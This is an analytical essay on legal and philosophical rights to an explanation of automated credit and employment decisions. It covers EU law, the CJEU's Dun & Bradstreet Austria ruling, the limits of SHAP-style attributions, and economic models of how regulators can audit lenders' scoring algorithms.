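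In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would rewrite Article 22, a change that EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. It would also let companies refuse access requests that they could show to be abusive. Turki reports that the European Trade Union Institute argued in a study that the package would weaken every EU worker's data rights. In March, however, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* noted that a first compromise draft among member states had dropped the change to Article 22. The governments settled their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that they would take it into negotiations with the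 other EU institutions. The existing articles apply until those negotiations end and a new law takes effect.

It is unclear whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*, gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and amended the Act. The amended *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed systems, which include those for employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Article 86 is not in Chapter III, so on its face it already applies. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A refused job applicant could therefore argue that she already has the right under Article 86, and the employer could answer that no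 system is legally high-risk yet.

American law requires a narrower explanation than the European "logic involved". Under Regulation B, a lender that denies credit must name the main factors that counted against the applicant, and they must be factors it actually scored. Saying that she fell short of the qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt her. So "length of employment" may be a legally complete answer, even though it doesn't tell her whether another six months in the job would be enough.

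### Ten euros a month

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman known in the court papers as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". It challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret protected anything else. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, finding that it had told CK too little for her to understand the score. The agency then told her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused,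 saying the agency had done enough.

CK appealed again, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert wanted her to receive the data the agency had used as factors, the mathematical formula, her own value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same calculation in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed her credit standing as very good, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

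The Vienna court asked what the GDPR required of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered on 27 February in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. They reasoned that people can't properly use their Article 22 right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in using the person's data. If the profile the agency gave the operator differed from the result it gave CK, the agency must explain the difference.

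For the same reason, the judges held that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. Neither would be concise or intelligible enough for the person to use. The complexity of the processing doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. For profiling like CK's, they suggested that the national court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

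The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally barred access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that believes an answer would reveal trade secrets, or other people's protected data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant sees. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice did not settle the dispute itself, which went back to the court in Vienna.

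The ruling does not entitle CK to the model's internals. A company could compute the kind of answer the judges suggested by resubmitting her application with one detail changed, without understanding the model's weights. But the company has to describe what it actually did, so one that buys a model it can't explain takes a legal risk. Someone also has to check that the description is true. The judges did not adopt the expert's list, and gave CK no separate right to everything she would need to verify the agency's account herself. If the agency claims secrecy, an official or a judge will compare its explanation with its formula, so her right to an explanation will depend on something very like an audit.

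### A refusal by 34 points

The judges' suggestion is, in effect, a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the idea in a 2018 article whose title promised explanations "without opening the black box". If *x* stands for the applicant's details, the method looks for altered details *x*′ that are as close as possible to *x* and would have passed:

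minimise distance(*x*, *x*′) subject to score(*x*′) ≥ cut-off

Take an invented bank with a cut-off of 400 and this rule:

score = 400 + 5 × income − 10 × debt + 8 × years in job − 20 × local default rate

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the local default rate is the percentage of past borrowers in the applicant's postcode who failed to repay. A woman earns €30,000 a year, owes €8,000, has been in her job for two years and lives where the rate is 6 percent. Her score is 400 + 150 − 80 + 16 − 120 = 366, so the bank refuses her.

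She is 34 points short. She could make them up by paying off €3,400 of her debt, by earning €6,800 more, or by staying in her job for another four years and three months. All three are true counterfactual explanations, and which one is closest depends on how the bank measures distance. If the bank measures it in euros, it will tell her to pay off €3,400.

This is useful advice if the bank keeps the same rule until she has saved the money. It may also expose a mistake. Suppose she owed €4,000 and a clerk had typed €8,000. With the right figure she would have scored 406 and got the loan. An auditor comparing approval rates between postcodes would not notice the error, but she would when the bank wrote to her about an €8,000 debt.

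The letter leaves out how much her address counted against her. A woman with the same income, debt and job who lived in a postcode with a 4 percent default rate would have scored 406. Postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, so the bank may be discriminating, and the letter would not reveal it even though everything in it is true.

She can't work this out by studying the letter more closely. Imagine a second bank that ignores postcodes:

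score = 280 + 5 × income − 10 × debt + 8 × years in job

Her score there is 280 + 150 − 80 + 16, which is again 366. Paying off €3,400 would again raise it to 400. The two banks would send her identical letters, both accurate, although only one bank lowered her score because of where she lives.

Adding the postcode to the letter would help, but the applicant still couldn't judge whether the bank was right to use it. That depends on whether the local default rate predicts repayment after accounting for income and debt, how many people the postcode rule excludes, and whether a rule without postcodes would predict repayment as well. She can't find this out from her own application alone, but an inspector could by examining the bank's records and testing many applications.

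### Explaining a decision and justifying a rule

Philosophers disagree about whether the applicant is owed an account of what caused her application to be refused, a defence of the rule behind the refusal, or both. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) makes the fullest case for the individual. It starts from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their own interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. To do this, people need to know the rules in advance so they can plan, and they need to know how someone applied the rules so they can find mistakes and hold people responsible. Vredenburgh argues that this interest is especially weighty in hierarchical institutions that people can't easily leave. She concludes that people in those institutions have a moral right to explanations of the rules and of how the rules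 produced the decisions about them, provided that explaining isn't too burdensome.

A trade union, a lawyer or a regulator can protect some of these interests on the person's behalf, often more competently, as with the postcode rule. But a lawyer contesting a particular refusal needs to know the grounds for it as much as her client does, so having a representative doesn't remove the need for an explanation. Planning is harder to delegate, because only the applicant can decide whether to pay off a debt or wait.

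Jocelyn Maclure makes a political argument in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021). He answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that we have built institutions to compensate, which require judges and officials to publish reasons that other people can dispute. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people who exercise public power must justify it on grounds that citizens can reasonably be expected to accept. Maclure thinks an AI system fails this test if it affects people's basic rights and interests but can't supply such grounds.

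Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reads Maclure's argument in two ways and thinks it fails on both. On the first reading, justice requires every decision to rest on knowledge of how the AI operates. But nobody has specified that requirement precisely, and regulators, doctors and patients would need different levels of understanding. On the second, someone must justify allowing AI in a given field. An official could do that by citing good test results, as she would for any other product, so the model's opacity need not matter. Da Silva defends opaque medical tools, at least those with lower risks, if they pass rigorous performance tests under public administrators. He points out that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in a model that was not itself explainable.

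Da Silva is persuasive about medicine, where doctor and patient usually want the same result and can often see later whether a treatment worked. A bank and an applicant have partly opposed interests, and if the bank refuses a loan, there is no later result to check. His argument shows that a regulator can responsibly approve an opaque model, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a person the model refuses needs no reasons. He also limits his own conclusion to health care.

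The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the duty to explain applies to a decision, not to the algorithm used to make it. A person refused a loan is owed reasons whether a clerk, a points table or a neural network made the decision, while a machine that sorts parcels may need no explanation, however complicated it is. This seems right, and it fits Bryson's remark about clockwork and hamsters. Regulators who follow Robbins would first ask how a decision affects people, and only then what technology the company used.

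His "catch" is more doubtful. He says that to judge whether an explanation is acceptable, we must already know which considerations should count, and that we could then write them into an ordinary program instead of using an opaque model. But we can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A bank may know that it should consider income and not ethnicity, yet still need data to work out how much weight to give income.

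The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues in *Explanation and justification* (2021) that citizens most need justification. Telling the applicant that her postcode lowered her score by 120 points explains the score. To justify it, a person with authority has to show that the community's rules permit a lender to count her neighbours' defaults against her, and take responsibility for that claim. A counterfactual explanation omits this justification. But requiring justification alone would let a bank cite respectable grounds that it hadn't used. The Court of Justice's demand for the principles "actually applied" guards against this, provided someone checks that the bank applied the principles it cites.

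The bank may owe a justification of its whole system even to people it has never refused. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who use computing systems to exercise power must be able to explain their decision-making to the political community. Competent members of that community need to be able to tell whether the power is legitimate, and they can't do so if only the person affected receives an explanation. Each loan applicant could receive a good letter while the bank quietly shut out a neighbourhood. Public justification is the right remedy for that, but it doesn't help the woman with the mistyped debt. If regulators' priorities include only public justification or only individual explanation, they will fail either the neighbourhood or the woman.

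### Whether people can spot the errors

These arguments for individual explanation assume that people can use the explanations they get. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested this with 8,860 adults. Participants were asked to imagine being five different applicants for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

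The researchers had built a simple decision tree from real credit files to predict missed payments. Two of the five decisions were correct, one an acceptance and one a refusal. The other three were mistaken refusals. In one, the algorithm used a debt collection record that the applicant's profile showed to be false. In another, it used only debt collection and left out favourable facts, including an income of £180,000. In the last, it did not use an income of £280,000 and other relevant facts.

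Each participant saw one of four explanations, assigned at random. The control, a data list, showed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and the averages for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used any of it. The second, a factor list, showed only the inputs the algorithm considered, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt. The third combined elements of both lists, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to that combination.

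| Outcome | Data list | Factor list | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that left out relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

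(Figures with a plus or minus sign are differences in percentage points from the data list.)

People who saw more of the algorithm's logic felt more confident and did worse overall. The exact rule was particularly unhelpful. Adding it to the combination cut the share who objected to the one-factor refusal from 71 to 59 percent. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants began to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense. They did not design the experiment to test this hypothesis.

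The result supports the Court of Justice's view that handing over an algorithm is a poor way to explain a decision. It doesn't show that people are better off with no explanation, because every group received one. The two faulty rules also turned down people with very high incomes, so participants could catch the mistake with common sense. The data list also let them compare the applicant with the average. Someone on an ordinary income might find a faulty rule much harder to recognise. But a real applicant knows her own finances and has a stronger reason to read the letter carefully.

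Several papers from 2026 criticize the explanations companies give more harshly. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, as described by SmarterArticles, found that most academic work meant to connect the law with methods of explaining AI fails to do so. Łukasz Górski, who works on law in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". German researchers argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong.

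The mathematical complaint is easy to follow in the loan example. If the average applicant scores 420, a method that scores each input's influence divides up the 54 points by which the woman fell short of that average. Whether she would in fact have repaid appears nowhere in the sum. The method could account for every point of her score, and the score could still be wrong about her. (Some of these methods also misdescribe the model, which is a separate problem.)

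"Hollow" is still too strong a word for an explanation that shows people the data used about them. More than nine in ten of the FCA's participants caught the false debt record, whichever explanation they saw. "Hollow" fits better when the rule itself is at fault. Only about half of those who saw the data list challenged the refusal that took no account of a £280,000 income, and fewer than a third of those who could read the exact rule did.

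## Explanations of scoring models, and rules that would require simple ones

A regulator needs to know whether a bank's explanation describes its model accurately before she relies on it as evidence. A bank that uses a neural network usually gets its explanations from separate software, which has to reduce a long calculation to a few lines. One of the most widely used methods gives each input a share of the score, based on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 idea for dividing a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributed.

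### Dividing up a score

A hypothetical lending model has two yes-or-no inputs, a steady job and a clean repayment record. It outputs 1, for approval, only if both inputs are 1. An applicant with both, written (1,1), gets the loan, and we want to know how much each input contributed to the approval.

The method starts from a comparison case, say (0,0), someone with neither a job nor a clean record. The software changes the inputs one at a time from the comparison values to the applicant's, measures how much the output changes at each step, and repeats this for every possible order. If it changes the job first, the output stays at 0, and changing the record then raises it to 1, so the record gets all the credit. If it changes the record first, the job gets all the credit. Averaging the credit over the two orders gives each input 0.5.

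Now suppose the comparison case is (1,0), someone with a job and a poor record. This person already has a job, so changing that input does nothing in either order, while changing the record always raises the output from 0 to 1. The job therefore gets 0 and the record gets 1. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same as before, and both calculations are correct, but the job accounts for half of the approval in the first calculation and none of it in the second.

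For any number of inputs, the rule is

share of input *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* is the set of inputs that come before *i* in the order, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison values. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion orders, so programs such as SHAP, the best-known software for this, estimate the average from a sample. They also usually compare the applicant with a group instead of one person. If half the group were (0,0) and half (1,0), the job would get 0.25 and the record 0.75.

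The choice of group matters even for a model that only adds up points. In that case, each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's figure and the group's average. The invented bank in the previous section gave 5 points per €1,000 of income and 8 per year in the job, and took away 10 per €1,000 of debt and 20 per percentage point of the local default rate. It refused a woman who scored 366 against a cut-off of 400. Here are her shares against two invented comparison groups:

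| Input | Her figure | Average of all applicants | Share | Average of those who just passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€ thousands) | 30 | 32 | −10 | 36 | −30 |
| Debt (€ thousands) | 8 | 7 | −10 | 8.5 | +5 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | −24 | 3 | −8 |
| Local default rate (%) | 6 | 5.5 | −10 | 5.5 | −10 |
| Score | 366 | 420 | −54 | 409 | −43 |

Her main weakness is her short time in the job if she is compared with all applicants. If she is compared with those who barely passed, her main weakness is her income, and her debt now counts in her favour. The official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule on reasons for refusing credit, allows either comparison, so a lender could lawfully give her either weakness as the main reason.

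Researchers have known about this weakness for years. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the choice of a single comparison case somewhat arbitrary. In one of its examples, changing how gender is coded in the data changes the shares if the comparison case is all zeros, but not if it is the average. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reports that accounting for strong correlations between inputs, instead of treating the inputs as independent, has a "profound effect" on the shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes the treatment of absent inputs as often the most consequential choice in Shapley attribution, and the source of much later disagreement. An inspector who reads that income was the main reason for a refusal therefore has to ask whom the bank compared the applicant with, and why.

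### Methods that disagree

Shapley attribution has several alternatives. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for cases similar to the applicant's. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often such methods disagree and how their users respond.

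Researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then ran six methods on models trained with four datasets, including records of 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods tended to disagree more about the loan data, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions.

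Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient method could show that a little more income would barely change the score, while SHAP attributes most of the gap between the applicant's score and the average to low income, and both could be right. LIME and SHAP also agreed closely on photographs when both used the same large patches of the image. But practitioners had no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations from different methods. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

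One proposed remedy is to train the model so that the explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method that lets developers adjust how much the explanations disagree. This could help engineers who use explanations to find bugs. It would help regulators less, because two methods can agree and both be misleading, and regulators could no longer treat agreement as independent confirmation.

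### What the shares can't tell an inspector

A regulator who fixed one method and one comparison group might still draw the wrong conclusion from the shares. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this for a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a comparison case to the real one. These methods are "complete", meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the comparison group's average. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model only adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

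Suppose a bank scores people on income alone, the average score is 420, and an applicant gets 366. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the difference between her score and the average, so the share for income must be −54, whatever the model does near her income. If she earned a little more, one model might raise her score, another might leave it the same, and a third might lower it because it learned something odd from a few old files. All three models give the same share, so she can't tell from it whether a raise would help.

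Bilodeau and colleagues turned this into a general result. Suppose someone uses only the shares to judge whether a model behaves in one way or another near a given case, for instance whether the score rises or falls with income. Her test has a sensitivity, the chance that it detects the behaviour when it is there, and a specificity, the chance that it raises no alarm when it isn't. Taking the worst case over all the models she might face, they proved that

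sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case she can do no better than guess.

The proof assumes that the comparison data include cases outside the small range she is asking about, which they nearly always do. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near her case and quite differently further away. Neural networks are flexible enough, but simple weighted sums are not, and for them the shares are reliable. The theorem would not be a problem for a regulator who knew that every bank used a points table, but she would hardly need SHAP either.

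Since real models might be better behaved than the worst case, the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one about credit approval) and three of images. They then checked whether six attribution methods, counting two versions of Integrated Gradients, correctly indicated how the output changed when they changed an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but nobody could know in advance when. These were small networks and standard research datasets, so a bank's model could behave better.

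Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. In one example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, more than 90 percent of the time and without false alarms, whether a model responds noticeably to small changes in ten inputs, as long as its output can't jump too sharply. A computer can quickly run a loan model that many times. An inspector who can query the model can therefore test it herself, and has little reason to rely on the bank's attributions. Anyone with access can also check a counterfactual explanation by entering the changed details, and the theorem doesn't apply to such explanations.

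### When the explainer has something to lose

Engineers debugging their own model want its explanations to be accurate, but a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may sue has other interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on this difference. It calls a setting cooperative if the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, as in scientific research or a hospital's work with a company that makes a diagnostic tool, and adversarial if their interests conflict, as with the refused loan.

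They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output, only different ways of summarising the calculation. They applied four explanation methods to one prediction about one person, from a model trained on income data with 12 inputs. One method, SHAP, gave the first input a large share, while another, DiCE, put most weight on the ninth. A company can choose the method, its settings and the comparison data, as well as the exact shape of the model. A bank that picks the most flattering of four defensible accounts hasn't lied, so a penalty for false statements may not deter it. Researchers have also shown that companies can deliberately make explanations of a biased model look innocent.

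Bordt and colleagues doubt that testing the explanations would solve this. An examiner with little access can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with more access would do better to test the decisions themselves. They conclude that a society unwilling to give a company any discretion has to forbid black-box models, whose calculations people can't follow, and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

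This conclusion is too strong if regulators can remove most of the company's discretion. Accounting standards stop companies from choosing each year how to measure their profits, and a regulator could similarly prescribe the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group. The company would still design the model, but around a test it didn't choose. Prescribing a method doesn't make it accurate, though, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem would still apply to a prescribed version of SHAP.

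The argument also does not cover the figures the bank entered about an applicant, which she can check herself. The bank's account of how much each figure mattered is the weakest evidence if the bank chose the explanation method and nobody else can run the model.

### Rudin's rule

Cynthia Rudin thinks regulators should require models that don't need a separate explanation. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate in late 2023, she proposed that nobody should use a black-box model for decisions with serious consequences for a person "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed for this task". She would apply this at least to bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She would allow exceptions where a model is always right or where people can easily check its output.

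The rule is meant for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and for outcomes nobody can predict with certainty, such as whether a borrower will repay. Rudin accepts that very complex models are better for images, speech and language, though she argues that even for images, people can often build a neural network whose reasoning can be followed. So the rule would cover the bank's model but not a chatbot's. Whether examining the inside of a language model can provide something comparable is a separate question.

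Her main example is 2HELPS2B, a score her laboratory developed with neurologists to predict seizures in critically ill patients. A neurologist checks recordings of the patient's brain activity for certain features, adds up the points for each, and looks up the total in a table of risks. A doctor who disagrees with the result can see which features produced it. Rudin says the score is as accurate as any black box anyone could build from the same data, and that it could be used in critical care only because people can understand it.

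The example is good evidence for her rule where an expert uses the model and checks the inputs herself, but weaker evidence that readable models protect the public. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people who saw the exact decision rule were worse at spotting decisions that ignored relevant facts. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier work in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect and correct mistakes. An inspector is probably more like the neurologist than the loan applicant, because she can compare a points table with the law line by line and see that it uses postcodes before anyone is refused a loan.

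Enforcing the rule would depend on who has to prove what. A bank that wants to keep its neural network could make a half-hearted attempt at a simple model and report that it was less accurate. To check this, someone would have to make a serious attempt using the bank's own data. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners told entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin says the organisers did not believe an accurate interpretable model was possible. By her account, newer algorithms have since produced models for the same data that are as accurate as deep learning and fit on an index card. A regulator who took the experts' word in 2018 would have granted the exemption.

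### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

Economists often assume that it does. Rudin says this assumption is mostly out of date for tabular data, and that many researchers don't know the newer algorithms. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) allows a partial check because it compares several kinds of model on the same credit task. The data came from about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each person. The models predicted whether each person would default within two years.

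The best model, a large collection of decision trees, had an average squared error of 0.0934. Logistic regression, which gives each variable one weight, had an error of 0.0955, about 2 percent higher. One neural network did slightly better than logistic regression and another did worse, which fits what Rudin says about deep learning. But Blattner and colleagues' simple model, a linear model with only five variables, had an error of 0.1103, about 18 percent higher than the best model's.

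Most of the loss therefore came from dropping variables rather than from giving up complicated combinations of them. A weighted sum of 518 variables is simple in one sense, since each weight has a fixed effect, but it won't fit on an index card and no applicant could follow it. The five-variable model was also a poor example of a simple model. It did worse than a commercial credit score used on its own, and Blattner and colleagues did not try the modern interpretable methods that Rudin recommends. Their results show that using a crude simple model can cause a significant loss, but they don't refute her claim that a good one need not.

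Small differences in accuracy can matter to a bank with millions of customers. "Equally accurate" could also mean several things, since two models may have the same average error and still lead the bank to refuse different people. A regulator applying Rudin's rule would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability, though Rudin's wording implies giving up none.

### A regulator who can learn only a little

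Blattner and colleagues also ask what a regulator should do if simplicity does reduce accuracy. In their mathematical model, a lender chooses a scoring formula and cares only about predicting repayment. The regulator cares about that too, but also has another aim, such as a smaller gap between the scores of minority and other applicants. She can take in only a short linear summary of the formula, which gives weights to a few variables.

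A regulator can ban complex scoring formulas, so that the lender has to use a short one that the regulator can see and control completely. Or the regulator can allow a complex formula and dictate only the weights in its summary. The lender then uses those weights in the summary and sets everything the summary leaves out as it likes.

To compare the two policies, let *f* be the lender's preferred score and *g* the regulator's. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should allow complex formulas if and only if

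error in summarising (*f* − *g*) < error in summarising *g*

where each error is the average squared difference that remains after the best short summary. In words, a ban is inefficient when the disagreement between regulator and lender is easier to describe briefly than the regulator's own ideal score.

Suppose repayment depends on hundreds of details in a complicated way, but the regulator objects only to the weight the lender's model puts on postcodes. The regulator can control that weight and let the lender keep its accurate model, so a ban on complex models would reduce accuracy unnecessarily. A ban makes more sense if repayment depends mainly on income and debt, while the lender's model uses a thousand details that each weakly indicate ethnicity, because a short summary can't capture what the regulator objects to. If a simple formula would predict as well as a complex one, a ban loses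 no accuracy. Rudin thinks this is usually the case, so she and the economists disagree mostly about the facts of credit data and less about the principle.

What the regulator learns also depends on which variables the summary includes. Most explanation tools are designed to describe a model's average behaviour, so they pick the variables that account for most of the variation in scores. In the invented bank, income might typically move scores by 75 points and the local default rate by 30. A tool that can report only one variable would report income, and the regulator would learn nothing about the postcode rule that worries her. Blattner and colleagues prove that she does better with a targeted tool, which picks the variables that best describe her disagreement with the lender. If she is worried about the gap between groups, these are the variables that best predict a person's group.

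They tested this on their credit data, approving everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent. The table compares the lender's choices under each policy, with five variables in each summary.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
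| Simple five-variable model only | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex model, average-behaviour summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted tool almost closed the approval gap and reduced accuracy less than the ban did. The average-behaviour tool picked variables about past repayment trouble, such as the share of accounts on which a person had ever fallen behind. The targeted tool also picked variables about access to credit, such as a person's average card limit. This is the best evidence in the debate that a regulator can learn something useful from a summary of a model she doesn't understand, as long as she chooses what it summarises.

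However, the near-zero figure is less impressive than it looks. It holds at one cut-off, and a gap of 4 percentage points in predicted repayment remained, which would matter if the lender used the score to set interest rates. The researchers had to use names and addresses to infer who belonged to a minority, and a regulator would probably have to do the same, because American law generally stops card lenders from asking. Everyone in the test already had a card, so the data contain little information about people whom lenders tend to refuse.

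In a second test, the regulator worried about defaults in a recession, and the two tools performed almost equally well. The error in the recession was 0.1555 with the targeted tool and 0.1564 with the average-behaviour tool, compared with 0.1959 for the simple model. The tools performed similarly because the variables that predicted default in general were also good at predicting it in a recession. Targeting matters most when the harm is unlike the outcome the model is built to predict.

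The theory also assumes that the lender is indifferent to the regulator's aim but doesn't work against it. A lender that wanted to exclude a minority could do so through the parts of the formula that the summary leaves out. The regulator also has to know the data and what she is looking for, and her summary has to come from the formula that the lender actually uses. Blattner and colleagues take these things as given, and they say that they don't model rules about how the lender builds its formula, so they can't tell us whether an agency would do better to spend its money on targeted tools or on process records.

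### Firms that choose to be hard to read

Bryson would let vendors decide how readable to make their models, as long as they answer for the harm. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, work out what a firm might choose if it expects inspectors. In their model, making an algorithm more explainable costs money but helps the firm find and fix its own mistakes. It may also help the inspector find those that remain. The firm's expected fine is

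(1 − *p*) × *m* × η × *F*

where *p* is the chance that the algorithm complies with the rules, *m* the chance of an audit, η the chance that an audit detects a violation, and *F* the fine.

Suppose a firm has an 80 percent chance of complying, a one in four chance of being audited, and a possible fine of €10 million. If its model is so opaque that an audit would detect only a fifth of violations, its expected fine is €100,000. With a more readable model, an audit might detect four-fifths of them, which raises the expected fine to €400,000. Readability may also help the firm raise its chance of complying to 90 percent, but the expected fine is still €200,000. The firm therefore has a reason to keep its model opaque unless readability saves it at least the extra €100,000 on its own checks.

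Lambin and Raizonville prove that audits encourage firms to make their algorithms explainable when explainability mostly helps the firm, but can make algorithms less explainable than they would be without audits when it mostly helps the inspector. Forcing firms to disclose how explainable their models are can help or hurt for the same reason. Inspectors may leave a firm with an explainable model alone because it has probably dealt with its problems, or they may audit it more often because they are more likely to find any that remain.

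These results come from algebra, not data on real firms, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the regulator has to prove the violation. Lambin and Raizonville note that firms would have much stronger reasons to use explainable models if they had to prove their innocence. They also suggest a minimum standard of explainability, which would have some of the same effect as Rudin's rule, though they admit it would be hard to define and measure. They assume that explainability makes models less accurate. If Rudin is right that it often doesn't, firms give up less by using readable models, but a guilty firm would still have a reason to avoid them. Leaving that choice to vendors is therefore riskiest when they have broken the rules, which is when inspectors most need a readable model.

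### When to look

A regulator also has to decide whether to act before a firm trains its model, between training and release, or after the model has been used. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025), a chapter circulated by the National Bureau of Economic Research, distinguishes the stage a rule covers from the stage at which someone checks compliance. A ban on complex models applies before training, and a test of the finished model applies before release, though an inspector might run that test only after something goes wrong.

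They illustrate the choice with a lender that can lend freely or cautiously. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. Before choosing, the lender learns more from its training data. A quarter of the time it learns that a bad economy is certain, and otherwise it learns that a good one has a two in three chance. The lender earns more by lending freely in either economy, but the regulator wants caution when a bad one is certain. The results below are in arbitrary units, and *c* is the cost of inspecting a model and the data behind it.

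| Rule | Lender's expected profit | Regulator's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Only cautious lending allowed | 2.5 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty whenever free lending meets a bad economy | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inspection of every model before release | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c* |
| Inspection only if free lending meets a bad economy | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

The blanket rule is too rigid because it stops the lender from lending freely even when the outlook is good. The heavy penalty has the same effect, since a lender that can't rule out a downturn lends cautiously. Inspecting the model lets the regulator judge what the lender did with the information it had. Inspecting only after a bad result gives the same outcome for a quarter of the cost, as long as the threat of punishment is serious enough to change the lender's behaviour beforehand.

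The chapter also notes that if free and cautious lending look alike in a summary of the model's overall behaviour, and only careless lending stands out, the regulator can't enforce the distinction she cares about. Gillis and colleagues think rules requiring simple models make most sense when inspection is very expensive, little is lost by keeping the model simple, or the firm's aims are far from the public's. The regulator may also know too little about the model's training to judge the result.

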